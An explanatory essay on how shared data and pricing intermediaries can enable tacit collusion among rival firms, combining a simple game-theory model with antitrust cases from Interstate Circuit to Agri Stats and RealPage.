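# Shared algorithmic intermediaries and tacit collusion among competitors

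## How a shared intermediary can help rivals keep prices high

Competing firms often rely on the same outside supplier for data, forecasts, software or advice. A shared algorithmic intermediary is an automated system, run by such a supplier, that takes in information from several rivals and sends back prices, reports or instructions. Many of these systems are useful. Pooled data can help a seller price its stock sensibly, and software reacts to supply changes faster than a sales department. But a shared system can also let rivals act together without any agreement between them, and economists, competition authorities and courts have been trying to work out when that happens and what to do about it. The best-known dispute concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords who compete for the same tenants. The same concern applies to AI systems that might check or negotiate commitments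 between rival AI laboratories, or between states.

The intermediary's role depends largely on competitively sensitive information, meaning nonpublic facts, such as current prices or release plans, that would help a rival predict or match a firm's conduct. Firms normally keep these facts from competitors but may readily give them to a vendor. A vendor with enough clients then knows things about the market that no single competitor knows.

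The legal ideas that judges apply to these systems are much older than the systems and come from disputes over cinema tickets, toys and electronic books. Some economics makes it easier to see what troubled the judges in those disputes.

### Two sellers and the temptation to undercut

A supracompetitive price is higher than the price rivals would set if each chose independently for its own gain. All sellers would like to charge one, but each would do even better by undercutting rivals who keep their prices high.

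Take two sellers who have no costs and whose products are similar but not identical. In each period a seller sells this many units:

q = 1 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price

If a seller raises its price, half of its lost sales go to the rival and the other half leave the market. Its profit is its price times q, the quantity it sells. Its most profitable price is 0.5 plus a quarter of the rival's price. The only price that satisfies this rule for both sellers is 2/3, which is the competitive price. Each seller then sells 2/3 of a unit and earns 4/9, or about 0.444.

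If the two sellers instead choose a single price together, each sells 1 − 0.5 × price. Profit peaks at a price of 1, where each sells half a unit and earns 1/2. The sellers' profit rises by an eighth, while their customers pay 50% more and get a quarter less. The damage is more than a transfer from buyers to sellers. Dorner (2021) points out in *Algorithmic collusion*, a review of the research, that firms that collude supply less than they would under competition, so some trades that would have benefited both sides never happen.

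If the two sellers competed only once, they could not sustain a price of 1. When one seller charges 1, the other maximizes its profit by charging 0.75. The undercutter then sells 0.75 of a unit and earns 9/16, or about 0.563, while the other seller's profit falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Both sellers would anticipate this, and the price would fall back to 2/3.

Sellers in real markets meet again and again, which changes the sum. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller puts on the next period's profit compared with this period's. The detection lag, L, is the number of periods before rivals notice that one of them has departed from the common course. Assume that once the loyal seller notices, both go back to the competitive price for good. Over the whole future, the two courses open to a seller are worth:

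- Holding the price: (1/2) ÷ (1 − δ)
- Undercutting: [9/16 × (1 − δ^L) + 4/9 × δ^L] ÷ (1 − δ)

The high price survives if holding it is worth at least as much as undercutting, which reduces to:

δ^L ≥ (9/16 − 1/2) ÷ (9/16 − 4/9) = 9/17, or about 0.53

The numerator of that fraction is what a cheating firm gains in each period before anyone notices, and the denominator is how far its profit drops when the rival responds.

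When the discount factor δ is 0.9, holding the high price is worth exactly 5. Undercutting is worth 4.56 if the rival notices after one period, 4.998 after six, and 5.06 after seven, so sellers will barely keep the price high with a six-period lag and will undercut with a seven-period lag. The longest lag that sustains the high price rises with the sellers' patience, from 2 periods at δ = 0.8 to 12 at δ = 0.95.

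The simplest way a shared intermediary can do harm is by helping sellers detect cheating sooner. In the example, the loyal seller's sales drop by a quarter when its rival cheats, but a month of weak demand looks much the same. If the rival discounts privately, the seller may take a long time to work out the cause. A hub that receives both sellers' transactions can detect the discounts immediately. If it shares this information, it can cut the lag from ten periods to one and stabilize a price that would otherwise have collapsed, even with no change in costs, demand or the sellers' patience.

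The severity of the response matters as well as its speed. Dorner distinguishes punishment that also hurts the punisher from a return to competition, and doubts that the latter counts as punishment, since a selfish firm would do the same anyway. In the example, the loyal seller responds by returning to competition. If it instead gave its product away forever, the cheating seller could earn at most 1/4 per period, the threshold would fall from 9/17 to 1/5, and at δ = 0.9 the high price would survive a lag of 15 periods. But the punisher would then earn nothing forever, and it is hard to see why a rival would believe the threat.

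The formula shows when a price of 1 can last, but not how two sellers would arrive at it. Charging 2/3 for ever is just as stable, and so are many prices in between. Sellers who cannot talk have to reach one of these prices by trial and guesswork. An intermediary that recommends a price to both of them can spare them that search.

Between full competition and full collusion there is a good deal of room, and economists often measure where a market sits with a profit-gain index. It places profits on a scale from the competitive level (0) to the joint-maximum level (1):

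index = (actual profit − 4/9) ÷ (1/2 − 4/9)

Suppose both sellers charge 5/6, halfway between 2/3 and 1. Each sells 7/12 of a unit and earns 35/72, which gives an index of 0.75. Half of the price rise brings in three quarters of the extra profit, so a modest price increase can correspond to a high index. If one seller undercuts at 0.75 while the other stays at 1, their average profit for that period gives an index of about 0.44. Experimenters use the index to report how far learning agents, programs that find their own prices by trial and error, have moved from competition.

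### Why the law looks for an agreement

The sellers in the example did not need to communicate. If each understands the arithmetic and expects the other to understand it too, both may keep the price at 1. This is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by watching and responding to one another, without an agreement. The buyers pay the same price they would pay to a cartel, but in the United States the cartel is a crime, while tacit collusion on its own is lawful.

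The standard authority on tacit collusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco*. Liggett, a maker of generic cigarettes, accused a larger rival of selling generics below cost to push Liggett into raising its prices, so that all the cigarette companies could keep earning high profits on their branded products. The Court described tacit collusion as firms in a concentrated market in effect sharing monopoly power, and called it "not in itself unlawful". It also thought tacit collusion was hard to achieve, because firms that cannot talk to each other have to rely on ambiguous signals, which rivals may misread, and an attempt to discipline a firm that strays is likely to set off a bout of real competition. Liggett lost because it had not shown that the scheme could plausibly have worked.

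The Court's doubts about tacit collusion in *Brooke Group* rest on the difficulty of signalling and discipline among firms that rely only on market information. A common system that sends every seller a price and tracks every seller's sales removes much of both difficulties, so those doubts may not apply to a market with such a system.

Dorner quotes a 1988 appeals case in which Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, explained why the law tolerates interdependent pricing. Breyer conceded that it is undesirable but saw no workable remedy, because a judge would have to order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will probably react. Such an order would be hard to write for the two sellers above. Whether they both charge 1 or both charge 2/3, each is doing the most profitable thing it can given what it expects of the other. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust 101 Tacit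 Collusion*, a law firm's guide, cites a 2015 opinion in which Judge Richard Posner held that the Sherman Act does not reach tacit collusion and doubted that it should.

The argument is about remedies, so it loses its force where a remedy exists. Merger law is the clearest example, because regulators can stop two firms from combining even though they could not later order the remaining firms to stop anticipating one another. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Brooke Group* itself that the law has long treated the price coordination threatened by excessive concentration as an injury that can justify blocking a merger. Intermediaries might be similar, since a court can order a vendor to stop collecting certain data, although it cannot easily control what a seller thinks about its rivals.

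For conduct other than mergers, the main US provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts read all of those nouns as meaning an agreement, which need not be written or even spoken. In *United States v. Apple, Inc.* (2015), Judge Debra Ann Livingston of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, distinguished independent decisions from an agreement, "tacit or express". A tacit agreement is illegal because the firms have committed themselves to a common scheme. Tacit collusion, despite its similar name, is legal because the firms have merely foreseen each other's moves.

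Parallel prices can result from either a conspiracy or independent decisions, so a plaintiff needs further evidence, which lawyers call plus factors. Livingston listed a shared motive to conspire, conduct that would have hurt each firm if it had acted alone, and heavy communication between the firms. The evidence has to make a conspiracy more likely than not, but it doesn't have to rule out every innocent explanation.

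European law covers slightly more conduct. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between firms, decisions by their trade associations, and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement, in which firms knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competing. This still requires some contact between them, direct or through a third party. Firms remain free to observe their rivals' conduct and adapt to it, so Article 101 does not forbid high prices as such either. But it does make it easier to act against firms that exchanged information without reaching an agreement. The article exempts cooperation that improves production or distribution or promotes technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit and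 that the firms restrict competition no more than necessary and leave a substantial part of it in place.

Section 1 has no such list of exemptions. US courts instead read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements, such as price-fixing among competitors, without examining their effects. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Most agreements get the second test, including vertical ones, which join firms at different levels of a market, such as a manufacturer and a shop. The per se rule applies chiefly to horizontal agreements, which join competitors. Much litigation is about which kind of agreement is involved, because a defendant who gets the rule of reason can argue that its conduct did more good than harm.

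### Hub, spokes and rim

An intermediary can make it harder to tell whether rivals have agreed with one another. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, rivals (the spokes) each deal with a common party (the hub), which coordinates their conduct. Every contract on file is vertical, between the hub and a spoke, so US courts usually require a rim, an agreement among the spokes themselves, before they treat the spokes as one conspiracy. The Second Circuit observed that the metaphor is a little misleading because a hub and spokes alone do not make a wheel. Often the evidence of a rim is that the spokes would not have accepted the hub's terms without an understanding that their rivals were accepting them too.

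*Interstate Circuit v. U.S.*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1939, shows how little evidence it can take to prove a rim, meaning an agreement among competitors that deal with the same intermediary. Interstate ran nearly all the first-run cinemas in six Texas cities. In July 1934 its manager sent identical letters, each naming all the recipients, to the eight companies that distributed about three quarters of the country's first-class films. Interstate would go on showing their best films at its top prices only if they stopped cheaper cinemas from later showing those films for under 25 cents or in double bills. Most of the cheaper cinemas charged 15 cents or less. The distributors imposed both restrictions in four of the cities, and the government had no direct testimony that they had discussed the plan with each other. The Court inferred an agreement anyway. It also held that the government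 could have won without proving an agreement, because each distributor knew that the others had received the same invitation, knew that the plan depended on all of them, and joined. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the letter had merely told each distributor what terms it must meet to keep an important customer.

The evidence was more direct sixty years later in *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, where Judge Wood (2000) upheld a finding that the toy retailer had organised a boycott by its suppliers. Warehouse clubs such as Costco were selling toys at a mark-up of about 9 percent, against 30 percent at Toys "R" Us, and the retailer asked toy makers to keep their ordinary products out of the clubs. The toy makers were reluctant to give up a growing outlet and feared that a competitor would take the business, so the retailer passed assurances between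 them. Its executive testified to passing on the message "I'll stop if they stop". The retailer later served as the clearinghouse for complaints about manufacturers who broke the agreement. Costco's toy sales had grown by 51 percent between 1991 and 1993. After the boycott took hold in 1993, they fell by 1.6 percent, while Costco's overall sales grew by 19.5 percent.

Toys "R" Us did both of the jobs that an intermediary can do. It told each toy maker what the others would do, and by taking complaints it shortened the time needed to detect a defection. Whether the toy makers had agreed among themselves was still open to dispute. In *Opinion of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, Swindle disagreed with the Commission's majority on this point, arguing that the retailer was so important to its suppliers that each had good reason to give in whatever the others did. Wood granted that some of the evidence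 fitted that reading. The finding survived because an appeals court asks only whether the Commission had substantial evidence for its view, and the executives' testimony supplied it. Without that testimony, Swindle's account of the same market would have been difficult to rebut.

Apple used a contract to make each publisher's decision depend on what the others did. In 2009 Amazon sold about 90 percent of electronic books in the United States and charged $9.99 for many new releases and bestsellers, a price the large publishers hated. Apple, about to launch the iPad, offered to let publishers set their own prices, up to a cap, in its new bookstore. But the contract also required them to lower a book's price in Apple's store if another shop sold it for less. A publisher that signed alone would have earned less per copy, and its books would still have sold for $9.99. The offer made sense only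 if enough publishers signed to force Amazon to give up control of its prices too. Apple's negotiator promised them all identical terms, kept them informed of how many had signed, and arranged calls between publishers that had signed and those that were hesitating. Five of the six large publishers signed, and within months all five had taken over pricing from Amazon and raised many prices.

Apple argued that it had only made a series of vertical deals in its own interest, and that the court should at least judge them under the rule of reason. The Second Circuit rejected this by two votes to one. The majority held that the choice of test depends on the kind of restraint, not on each participant's place in the market, so a party that organises a price-fixing conspiracy from outside faces the same per se rule as those inside. Judge Dennis Jacobs, in dissent, accepted that Apple had organised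 the publishers but would have weighed the benefit of a new competitor to Amazon. The Justice Department's *Second Circuit Affirms Apple's Liability for Per Se Unlawful E-Book Price-Fixing Conspiracy* quotes its antitrust chief, Bill Baer, as saying that a company may not knowingly take part in such a conspiracy, whatever its role or reason for joining. On that reading, a software vendor's liability would depend mainly on whether it took part knowingly.

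All these hubs involved people who wrote letters, made calls and later gave evidence. A program that collects data from twenty sellers and returns twenty prices may leave no such evidence, and its users may know very little about what it does with their rivals' data. We can still use the old cases to decide where to look.

### Five questions to put to any intermediary

1. What private information goes in? A service that works from public prices knows no more than a diligent competitor could find out. One that receives actual transactions knows who has cheated. The order against Toys "R" Us, which Wood upheld, barred the retailer from even asking its suppliers what they were shipping to discounters.

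2. What comes out, and to whom? Apple told hesitant publishers how many others had signed, and that number was enough to move them. An old average over many firms gives a seller little to react to. A rival's price from this morning gives it a great deal, and a recommendation that the system has calculated from that price may convey much the same thing without displaying it.

3. Does the intermediary advise or decide? Users who can ignore a recommendation, and often do, still make their own decisions. If the system sets the price itself, or makes refusal tedious enough that hardly anyone bothers, the sellers may have handed their decisions to a common agent.

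4. Whose gain is it built to serve? Interstate and Toys "R" Us were protecting their own businesses from cheaper competitors. A vendor whose fees rise with its clients' revenue has a different motive that points the same way. The answer can also be harmless: in the two-seller market, a program that maximises one client's profit and takes the rival's price as given will lead toward 2/3, whereas one that maximises the clients' joint profit will lead to 1.

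5. How does anyone punish a departure, and how soon? Interstate threatened to stop showing a distributor's films at its top prices. In the two-seller market the penalty is only a return to competition, and it works when it comes within six periods. An intermediary may never penalise anybody itself and still make the penalty effective, if it lets the other sellers see quickly enough that one of them has cut its price.

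## Airline fares, Eturas and Agri Stats: early shared information systems

Governments took action against rivals over shared computer systems long before any such system could learn from data. In 1992 the US government sued eight airlines over the database that published their fares and carried signals between them. Twenty years later Lithuania fined thirty travel agencies over a notice on their booking platform, which imposed a rule on them. In 2023 the US government sued Agri Stats, a company that had spent decades compiling meat processors' private accounts, which let the processors monitor one another.

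### Airline Tariff Publishing: haggling through fare notices

The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP) collected fares from the airlines and sent them to every other airline and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. A fare could include a first ticket date (when sales began), a last ticket date (when they ended), and a footnote code pointing to further conditions. All of these have ordinary uses. For example, travel agents need the last ticket date to know when a sale ends.

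The government alleged that the airlines used these fields to negotiate. An airline that wanted a higher fare would file it with a future first ticket date. Its rivals saw the filing and could match it, ignore it or file a different proposal. *The Proposed Final Judgement in United States V. Airline Tariff Publishing*, the record of a House hearing in April 1993, describes several rounds in which airlines changed the fare, added or dropped routes, and traded fare changes in one market for changes in another. The bargaining ended when they had all filed the same fares with the same first ticket date.

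The future date let an airline propose a higher fare at almost no cost. In the two-seller market, where the competitive price is 2/3, a seller that raises its price to 1 alone loses half its sales and a quarter of its profit for as long as its rival stays at 2/3. An airline could propose an increase without selling any tickets at the new fare because, as the Department of Justice pointed out, the fares under discussion were often not yet on sale.

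Last ticket dates worked in the same way for discounts. An airline could put an end date on a cheap fare, wait to see whether its rivals put the same date on theirs, and extend its own if they did not. Footnote codes let an airline link fares on different routes. Suppose one airline offers a discount on a route that a second airline dominates. The second matches the discount and also cuts its fare on one of the first airline's best routes, giving both cheap fares the same footnote code and end date. The first airline can read the shared code and date as an offer to end both cuts if it withdraws its discount, and a threat to continue them if it doesn't.

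Anne Bingman, who ran the department's antitrust division, called these exchanges "conversations just as direct and detailed" as those conspirators hold by telephone. Deseret News' *Airlines to Settle Price-Fixing Charges*, which quotes her, reports the government's estimate that they cost passengers up to $500 million in higher fares from 1988 to 1992. The Department of Justice described the domestic industry as a $40 billion one. If that was a typical year's sales, passengers paid well under 1 percent extra on average, though the increases on particular routes may have been much larger.

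The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* records that the government sued ATP and the eight airlines on 21 December 1992 on two claims. The first was ordinary price-fixing and alleged that the airlines had agreed on particular fares. The second challenged how they ran the database, which their industry owned. This second claim mattered because it did not require proof of an agreement on any one fare, and because it pointed to a remedy that a court could order. Judges had worried that they could not order a firm to ignore its rivals' likely reactions, but they could order it to stop publishing fares that nobody could buy.

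United and USAir settled the day the government sued. The other six airlines and ATP agreed to almost the same terms in March 1994, so no court decided whether the filings amounted to an agreement. The decree banned first ticket dates. It also banned most last ticket dates, with an exception for the end of a new promotion. The later settlement allowed a few more exceptions than the earlier one (Federal Register, 1994). The decree also barred the airlines from using codes and footnotes to link one fare with another.

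ATP kept operating, and an airline could still see its rivals' current fares almost at once, so it could detect a fare change about as quickly as before. But an airline that wanted a general fare increase now had to charge the higher fare to real customers and risk losing them until its rivals followed.

### Eturas: a notice that changed the prices of those who ignored it

Eturas ran a Lithuanian booking system that travel agencies used to sell package tours on their own websites, at discounts they chose themselves. In August 2009, according to Steptoe's *Cartel Liability in the Online Space Requires More Than a Sent E-mail*, Eturas sent some of them a questionnaire asking what discount the system should apply. It then announced through the platform's internal mailbox that it would limit online discounts to 0–3 percent, and it changed the software to match. An agency that had been giving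 5 percent off a €1,000 holiday now charged €970 instead of €950, even if nobody there had read the notice. Agencies could still give larger discounts, but this took extra technical steps.

Lithuania's Competition Council fined Eturas and the agencies in 2012. Cooley's *European Court Provides Guidance on Application of Antitrust Rules to IT Platforms* (2016) stresses that the council's finding did not rest on any evidence of contact between the agencies. De Bandt's *The Court of Justice sheds light on the finding of concerted practices* reports that several agencies told the council they had never received the notice or had not read it. A court in Vilnius upheld the decision in 2013 but cut the fines because the agencies had been passive, according to Simmons & Simmons' *ECJ rules that an automatic fee discount cap*. On a further appeal, Lithuania's highest administrative court asked the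 Court of Justice of the European Union how far silence could count as taking part.

The agencies' best argument was that they had merely kept using a product after its supplier changed it. According to Mondaq's *EU Court Considers Antitrust Liability for Failing to React to Third-Party Actions*, the Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, answered that each agency had received the notice, knew the others had too, and could expect them all to comply with the cap. Interstate's letter to the film distributors, which listed all their names at the top, had created the same kind of shared knowledge.

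In *Case C-74/14, Eturas* (2016), the CJEU made an agency's liability depend on whether it knew about the notice. Sending the notice did not by itself prove knowledge, because the agency was entitled to the presumption of innocence. A national court could infer knowledge from the sending together with other evidence, as long as the agency had a fair chance to rebut the inference. The technical cap alone could not establish liability either, unless other evidence showed that the agency had tacitly agreed to it.

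The CJEU held that if an agency knew of the cap, a court may presume that it took part in a concerted practice, unless it publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities or rebutted the presumption with other evidence, such as a record of systematically giving larger discounts. *Inadvertent Collusion in E-Commerce* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2016) explains that a clear objection sent to the Eturas administrator would have been enough distancing, which was sensible because an agency might not know who the other recipients were. The Lithuanian court applied the guidance later that year.

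This rule is stricter than it may look, but the software justifies much of that strictness. A firm that ignores an ordinary invitation to fix prices goes on charging its own prices, but the Eturas software cut an agency's discounts even if the agency ignored the notice, so outsiders could not tell silence from compliance. The rule also rewards firms for not opening their messages, which is an obvious weakness. On the same facts, an American plaintiff would have had to persuade a court that the agencies had agreed among themselves, forming a "rim", although *Interstate Circuit* would have been a strong precedent.

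### Agri Stats: an auditor for the meat industry

Agri Stats, founded in Indiana in 1985, collected figures from meat processors and sold the results back to them as benchmarks. It imposed no price and at first sight carried no messages between them. According to the government, its subscribers accounted for at least 90 percent of US sales of broiler chickens (those raised for meat), at least 80 percent of pork and about 90 percent of turkey.

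The government's complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), describes how Agri Stats collected its data. When a company subscribed, Agri Stats sent a specialist to spend two or three weeks mapping the company's accounts onto a standard format. After that, the data came directly from the company's ledgers and covered feed costs, bird weights, death rates, wages, production line speeds, and the customer, price and amount of every sale. A subscriber had to supply complete data for all its plants or it got no reports, a policy Agri Stats called "give-to-get".

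The company then audited the data, which made it difficult for processors to leave out a plant or shade their figures, as one that was quietly expanding or discounting would have had reason to do. According to the complaint, the firm boasted in a presentation that its information was more trustworthy than what a processor might hear directly from a competitor. Cartels lack such reliable information. A good auditor provides it, and a common verifier for rival AI labs would need to be as trustworthy. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains the later settlement, lists reliability among the features that make an exchange of information dangerous, and cites a trusted third party that audits the data and discloses its sources as one way to achieve it.

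Processors cared which of their competitors took part. Tyson was reluctant to submit data for all its pork plants, and Agri Stats promised to bring in JBS and Hormel, kept Tyson informed of its progress and signed both within the year. When Seaboard temporarily left the pork reports in 2017, a vice president at Smithfield wrote to ask when it would return. Apple had similarly told hesitant publishers how many others had signed, but the publishers were agreeing to a new way of setting prices, while the processors were agreeing to share information.

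The most contentious product was the weekly sales report, whose data was between 6 and 13 days old. It sorted meat into narrow categories, such as marinated chicken drumsticks, chilled and packed in jumbo trays. For each category, a processor saw its own price, the national average, the average for the most expensive quarter of sales, and its rank, with the highest price ranked first. In the drumstick example, the processor ranked seventh out of eight. The report then gave the revenue the processor was losing by charging less than the average. Agri Stats' consultants went through these "opportunities" with subscribers, and one consultant might advise several competitors.

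A seventh-placed seller has little to fear from raising its price, because a customer who shops around will mostly find higher prices elsewhere. If every seller reasons like this, the average price rises. Suppose three sellers charge 100, 110 and 120, for an average of 110. If the cheapest seller raises its price to 110, the average rises to about 113. When the two sellers now below the average raise their prices to match it, the average passes 115. If no seller ever lowers its price, all three end up close to 120. If the most expensive seller had cut its price to the average just as readily, all three would have met at 110.

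In January 2010 Tyson's average price for chicken in supermarket trays was 3.8 cents a pound below the national average, and the company set out to close the gap. The national average seems to have been rising too, since one Tyson executive observed that the company had to raise prices faster than its competitors did. By May 2012 Tyson had raised its average price for these products by more than 20 percent. Feed costs and demand also affect chicken prices, so the whole rise cannot be attributed to the Agri Stats reports. Stronger evidence comes from a Tyson sales executive, who testified to knowing of no case in which the chicken sales team had used the reports to reduce a price. A Smithfield executive gave the same answer about pork.

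Agri Stats also showed processors each other's production, sometimes in advance. Its monthly reports included the number of young breeder hens that each plant had placed on farms. These hens start laying about six months later, and their chicks then have to hatch and grow. Since the figures were at most 60 days old, competitors could learn of a planned expansion at least four months before it produced any extra eggs. The lag in the detection-lag formula can then be zero, because rivals may respond before the expanding firm has gained anything. In that case, even a very impatient firm has no reason to deviate from collusion. The former chief executive of Sanderson Farms told investors in 2009 that he would not increase production because he could see from Agri Stats data that nobody else was going to.

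### Working out who was who

Agri Stats replaced the names of plants and companies with numbers, but this gave limited protection because each report usually began with a list of the plants and companies in it. A reader who knew the industry could look for a plant with an unusual feature, match it to the list, and then follow it through the other reports. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that Agri Stats often printed figures to four decimal places, which made them easy to recognise when they reappeared.

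The sales reports hid competitors' prices inside averages, but some categories had only two sellers. In that case a seller that knows its own sales, the total quantity and the average price can calculate its rival's price exactly:

rival's price = (average price × total quantity − own price × own quantity) ÷ (total quantity − own quantity)

If a company sold 40,000 pounds at $1.50 a pound, and it and a rival together sold 100,000 pounds at an average of $1.62, the company can calculate from those figures alone that the rival charged an average of $1.70.

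According to the complaint, many processors regularly tried to identify the companies in the reports. An employee at Mountaire, a chicken company, considered this part of her job, and Tyson held meetings across several departments for what it called the "naming process". A Butterball employee claimed to be able to identify the companies in one turkey report with complete certainty. Subscribers told Agri Stats staff about this over the years, and the company kept issuing the same reports. Its staff sometimes told subscribers directly how they compared with particular competitors. In 2016 an account manager told Cargill that its ground turkey at Walmart cost about 20 cents more than one supplier's and 11 cents less than another's.

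The extent of the practice is less certain than the complaint suggests. Judge Sunil Harjani of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois examined the evidence against five processors in *In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation* (2026), a private suit brought by turkey buyers. He found some sign of the practice at Butterball and Jennie-O, an isolated email at Perdue, and nothing at Prestage or Foster. The buyers' experts had shown how a processor could calculate a rival's price, but the buyers had no evidence that any processor had done so. In the parallel pork litigation, by contrast, there was evidence that processors had tried to identify each other and had succeeded an estimated 60 percent of the time.

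### Why buyers could not subscribe

Supermarkets, restaurants and farmers also asked for the reports, but Agri Stats refused. An employee told a restaurant group that it would be awkward if a buyer began a negotiation with Tyson by quoting Tyson's own profits. The company's president attributed the policy to loyalty, saying that its customers were the producers and that it did not come between them and their buyers.

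If buyers had known when they were paying more than the average, they would have demanded reductions, and price cuts might have balanced price rises. Because of the refusal, only the sellers had the information, so most corrections were price increases. In the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Agri Stats to End Exchange of Competitively Sensitive Information*, the acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, called it a significant red flag when companies consider information too sensitive for the wider market but not for their closest competitors.

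Agri Stats says that its reports made the industry more efficient. Its president, Eric Scholer, told Agri-Pulse, in *DOJ, Agri Stats reach settlement*, that for over forty years they had helped chicken producers expand production and cut costs, to the benefit of consumers. The claim has some merit. A plant manager who learns that other plants get more meat from the same feed has a reason to find out how. In its impact statement, the government accepts that such exchanges can help weaker firms catch up, but adds that a firm has less reason to innovate if its rivals can copy it quickly. The defence fits the reports on feed and yields much better than the sales reports, because knowing that a competitor charges more for drumsticks doesn't help a firm run a slaughterhouse more cheaply. The defence also doesn't explain why a restaurant could not buy a copy.

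### What happened to prices, and in court

The government's economist, Marc Rysman, tested the claim that processors responded to the reports more by raising prices than by cutting them. He found that they were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats had marked as low as to cut one it had marked as high.

He also studied what happened after Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of the private lawsuits. After accounting for other influences, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent when the processors stopped taking part, and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent. These effects are large, but they are the top of a range, and the pandemic disrupted meat markets only months later. Bacon is a better test because Agri Stats both started and stopped a bacon report. Bacon prices rose by more than 20 percent after the report began and fell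 by about 8.6 percent after it ended. Rysman was the plaintiffs' expert, and the case settled before Agri Stats could challenge his figures at trial.

Judges have reached different conclusions about Agri Stats. In 2023, a court in Illinois rejected the information-exchange claim in the chicken litigation, finding that the data was too old and that there was little evidence of harmful use. In March 2025, Judge John Tunheim in Minnesota let the pork buyers' claims go forward (Bloomberg Law, *Agri Stats, Pork Producers Blocked From Ending Price-Fixing Case*, 2025). In February 2026, he also refused to end the government's case without a trial, finding that "numerous fact issues remain" (MLex, *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied*, 2026).

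Harjani's July 2026 turkey ruling is the clearest test so far of whether an information service can be the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement. He held that Agri Stats was not a hub because it had never demanded that processors raise their prices or assured any of them that the others would. In the Toys "R" Us case, the court had found a rim, meaning an agreement among the suppliers, because the retailer passed such assurances between them. Harjani also dismissed the separate rule-of-reason claim against the information exchange, comparing the reports to the averages that a maple flooring trade association had lawfully circulated in the 1920s.

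The second part of the ruling rested heavily on how the buyers argued the point. They gave it five pages of a sixty-page brief and did not explain how their experts' price estimates applied to the reports alone. Harjani wrote that other cases about Agri Stats data might have different outcomes. He sent Butterball, Jennie-O and Prestage to trial on a claim that processors had agreed to restrict supply, but the evidence for that claim was more traditional and included emails and direct conversations between competitors. The first trial was set for 8 October, according to A&O Shearman's *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment And Sends Turkey Price-Fixing Claims* (2026). In November a judge approved settlements worth about $90 million involving six turkey producers, according to PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026).

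### The Agri Stats settlement

A judge was due to try the government's case from 18 May 2026, but the parties filed a proposed settlement on 7 May. The advocacy group Economic Liberties condemned the department for dropping the case. Agri Stats has had to follow the settlement's terms since Tunheim signed an interim order on 18 May. The public had at least 60 days from early June to comment, and as of early December there was no report that the court had entered the final judgment.

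| | Before | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Weekly and monthly sales reports, with advice on increases | No sales reports and no advice based on prices |
| Costs and output | Often by plant or company | With few exceptions, industry or quartile averages |
| Participants | Usually named and ranked | Neither named, counted nor ranked |
| Age of data | 6 to 13 days, or 30 to 60 days | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days after a production decision |
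| Who can buy | Processors | Anyone interested, with few exceptions |

Agri Stats's subsidiary, Express Markets, may keep publishing broader price averages, which it already sells to both buyers and processors. A monitor chosen by the Justice Department will check Agri Stats's compliance for seven years.

The settlement roughly follows the distinction that the efficiency defence suggests. Processors can still compare their costs with the rest of the industry, but they no longer receive weekly prices, and a firm that deviates from its rivals' conduct should be much harder to identify. Processors may still be able to infer some information about individual rivals. Where a statistic covers at least half of a segment's sales, it must include at least three processors, none with more than 70 percent of the data. If three firms contribute 70, 20 and 10 percent, and the firm with 20 percent can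 guess who the other two are, it can subtract its own data and know that seven-eighths of the remainder comes from its largest rival.

The 90-day delay is also shorter than the chicken production cycle. If placing breeder hens counts as a production decision, a report could still show the placements about three months before the hens begin to lay. The report would show only an industry total or average, and supermarkets could buy it too, but processors would still know that the supply of chicken was going to increase.

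## RealPage and apartment rents

RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, is the largest commercial provider of software that recommends rents for American apartment buildings. Agri Stats showed meat processors how their prices compared with the market and left them to set new ones, whereas RealPage calculates the price. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. RealPage denies wrongdoing and settled with the department before any trial, so the description of how its software worked comes mainly from its accusers.

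### From lease records to a daily rent

RealPage's two main products, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar, took data every day from the systems that landlords use to run their buildings. According to the Department of Justice, this data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and tenants' responses to them, and occupancy forecasts. Besides the asking rents that anyone can look up on listings websites, these records showed what tenants had agreed to pay and how many apartments were about to become vacant. A third product, Lease Rent Options, relied on figures that landlords typed in, and some entered private information about their competitors.

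AIRM uses three statistical models. AI Demand estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a particular building. AI Supply I and AI Supply II estimate how likely existing tenants are to renew, before and after the landlord has approved a renewal offer. The software compares these forecasts with a target number of leases. If 40 leases on two-bedroom apartments are about to end and the models predict 24 renewals, the landlord needs 16 new tenants to fill the building. If the models predict 20 new tenants at the current rent, the software can recommend a higher one. If the target were 12 new leases, the same demand would support an even higher rent, and four apartments would stay empty.

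According to the complaint, the software then applied "guardrails" that could override this calculation. It used competitors' private data to set a floor and a ceiling for each rent, and it could recommend rents above the ceiling but not below the floor. Suppose the floor is $1,800, the ceiling is $2,200, and the models alone would recommend $1,700, $2,000 and $2,300 on three different days. The software would raise the lowest figure to $1,800 and leave the highest unchanged, so the average recommendation would rise from $2,000 to about $2,033. If both limits were firm, the average would stay at $2,000. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a type of apartment had reached its target occupancy.

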